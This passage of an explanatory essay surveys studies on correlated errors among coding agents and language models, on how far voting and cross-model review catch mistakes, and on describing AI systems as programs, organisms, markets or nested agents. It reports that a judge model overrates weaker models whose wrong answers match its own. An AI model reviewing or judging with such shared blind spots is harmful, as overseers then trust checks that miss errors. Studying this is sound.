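Human errors are correlated too. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, varying the model, the software around it and the programming language. On 429 of a million tests, at least two of the 48 programs failed, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points where the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

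Majority voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, although one program accounted for over half of the single-program failures. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. But 27 of the 48 programs passed every test, and the 10,296 groups with at least two of those programs could not fail. In the remaining 7,000 groups, voting could eliminate all failures only if no two programs in the group failed on the same input, which was true of 1,548 groups, or 22%.

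Programs written by one model do worse on this kind of test. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and measured how much voting among the programs improved reliability. Voting among five programs by the same model gave 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five by different models gave 44%.

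Programs written under different prompts failed together almost as often as programs written under the same one. This suggests that team members who differ only in their job titles may also tend to fail together, although the prompts in this study asked for step-by-step or unconventional solutions and did not assign roles. The study may also overstate the correlation, because its baseline treats every test within a category as equally hard. Copies of a strong model can still be more reliable than a diverse team of weaker ones. Groups from one model were more reliable overall than mixed groups, at 94% compared with 91%, perhaps because the strongest models had supplied more of the programs that passed the initial screening.

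Choosing models from different companies only partly prevents shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. A model used as a judge also overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake.

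Some wrong answers are tempting, so even independent solvers would agree on them more than 33% of the time. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. On average, pairs among their 38 models still failed together more often than expected by chance.

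They also looked for a way to identify pairs that fail together less. For two texts $x$ and $y$, they computed

$$\text{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}},$$

where $C$ is the length of a text after compression and $xy$ is the two texts joined together. If each compresses to 1,000 bytes and the two together compress to 1,400, the distance is 0.4. Unrelated texts score close to 1, because neither helps to compress the other. After correcting for how often each byte occurred, Tieman and Markou found that models whose texts differed more in structure had fewer failures in common on all ten benchmarks. The relationship was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22, and even the most different pairs failed together more than chance. Differences in meaning alone did not predict failures.

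Correlated errors can also make a large committee worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Including weak models may explain some of that gap. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, which the paper cites as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. But if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

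These studies mostly concern answers and programs, whereas separation of duties depends on review. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Separate reviews by the same model shared 52% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37 to 46%. One review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two by the original model found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one. A small model from another company was no better than the original. The study has a single author and incomplete records for the same-model reviews, so it needs repeating.

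Song's results also give little support to the idea that a fresh context is enough. A model reviewing its own work scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session where it wrote the work, on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms. The difference was not significant.

Separating duties between copies of a model can still be worthwhile if the reviewer has evidence that the author lacked. Waites's Corroborator compares claims with source documents, and a tester can run the code. A document or a failed test is unaffected by the model's misconceptions, although the model may still misread it. Developers can measure how much a reviewer adds by planting errors and counting how many both the author and the reviewer miss.

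The other kinds of system have even less separation. A "critic" voice in one model's reasoning has no separate evidence for correcting the voice it criticises. In a dense network, a backup head that restores an answer after another head is ablated is not an independent check, because both heads may depend on the same mistaken information.

### Programs, organisms and markets

An investigator could also describe an AI system as a program, an organism or a market. Each comparison suggests looking for different things.

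| Description | What to look for | A prediction that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Roles, messages and managers | Changing one part's message redirects the parts that receive it |
| Program | Variables and the steps that act on them | A short algorithm reproduces the behaviour on new inputs |
| Organism | Working parts that nobody specified, often with several functions | Damage to one part affects functions that look unrelated |
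| Market | Competition for something scarce | Making one option more costly moves users to close substitutes |

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that once AI systems become complex enough, researchers should study them as biologists study living things. They aim to discover a system's functional organisation, meaning how its working parts act together to produce its behaviour. Researchers break a capacity down into smaller functions, locate each one in the system, and then try to rebuild the whole from what they have learned. The parts need not be neurons or layers that a designer defined.

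Kästner and Crook's main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team traced how it detects curves through five layers and about 50,000 parameters. To check that the neurons weren't just recognising particular curved objects, the team tested them on artificial images, and the neurons responded to curves whatever the colour or fill. The team then set the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of the circuit, and the new network responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, meaning that the account would probably have failed it if the account were false.

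The same example also supports the comparison with a program, because the team could describe the circuit as a simple algorithm in a few English sentences. Treating the network as an organism guided their search, and the circuit they found resembled a program. But nothing in the published account required managers or messages with particular recipients. An organisational description of the circuit would have to predict something that the algorithm doesn't.

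Chirimuuta describes the comparison between brains and programs as most likely to fail over the separation of software from hardware. Engineers built computers to keep the two separate, so a programmer can ignore the electronics. In the brain, the processes that keep a cell alive may also help to process information. Neural networks run on ordinary computers, so one can ignore the electronics, but that doesn't guarantee a tidy level of description above the weights.

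The market comparison suits mixture-of-experts models best. DeepSeek-V3 spreads tokens evenly across its experts partly by adding a number to each expert's score, lowering that number when the expert receives too many tokens and raising it when the expert receives too few. Lowering the number works like raising a price. The router's formula guarantees that this first drives away the tokens for which another expert scored almost as high, so observing it would be a weak test of the comparison. A more informative test would be to remove an expert and continue training. If the comparison is useful, the experts that already handled similar tokens should take over most of the removed expert's tokens, which a chart of fixed departments gives no reason to expect.

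### Agents made of agents

All these comparisons leave open whether the parts of a system, or the whole, have goals. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that AI safety needs a mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents, as a company is made up of departments and a state is made up of citizens. He hopes for something like game theory, which replaced scattered advice about war and board games with a common set of concepts.

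Such a theory would have to represent the whole and its parts as the same type of object. A model in which agents vote to produce a contract would fail, because a contract is not an agent. The theory would also have to represent goals and beliefs, and describe real conflicts between levels, including cases where the whole gains agency at the expense of its members. Kulveit gives the example of an AI system with one part that tracks helpfulness and another that tracks harmlessness. A theory might describe how the two interact as the system prepares data for its own further training.

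A larger agent need not be more powerful than its members. Kulveit gives the example of a university's tea appreciation society, which has some agency but not much. His "hierarchy" therefore describes nesting and does not imply that the larger agent is in charge.

One commenter rejected his essay's starting point, arguing that even a single human mind is poorly described as a collection of agents and that this idea is more popular among computer scientists than among neuroscientists. The commenter expected future AI systems to have components with different abilities and tendencies, but thought that calling them agents would not be very useful. The commenter also worried that AI alignment researchers rely too heavily on formal theories, since people usually understand economies and minds by combining several partial tools.

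For teams of agents, the disagreement is mostly about the team as a whole, because its members already pursue goals in a fairly plain sense. The disagreement is sharper for parts of a single model. Principal-agent reasoning fails for attention heads because they have no separate losses, but a network trained on one loss could still contain larger structures that behave as if they had different goals. The table's "no" for separate interests means only that the parts were not trained on separate losses, so it doesn't rule out such structures.

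Kulveit would count a system as hierarchical, in his sense, if it helped to take the intentional stance towards both the whole and its parts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used this term for predicting what something will do by attributing beliefs and goals to it. The reply's objection, that attributing agency to the parts adds nothing useful, would presumably not apply where doing so improved predictions.

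Both sides could therefore learn from the same experiment. Suppose researchers identify a part of a model that seems to pursue harmlessness, and block the route by which it usually affects the answer. If it is only a mechanism with a tendency, its influence should fall, or other parts should compensate in ways predictable from their earlier responses. If it is usefully described as an agent, it should find another route that also serves harmlessness, including in situations unlike those used to identify it. Recovery alone would not show agency, since counterweights and normalisation produce self-repair without any goal. The researchers would have to write down both predictions first and test them on new cases. Even if the agent prediction held, it would support only the claim that some parts behave like agents. To show that the field needs a formal theory of them, Kulveit would also need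 a theory that predicts conflicts between levels better than an informal description does.
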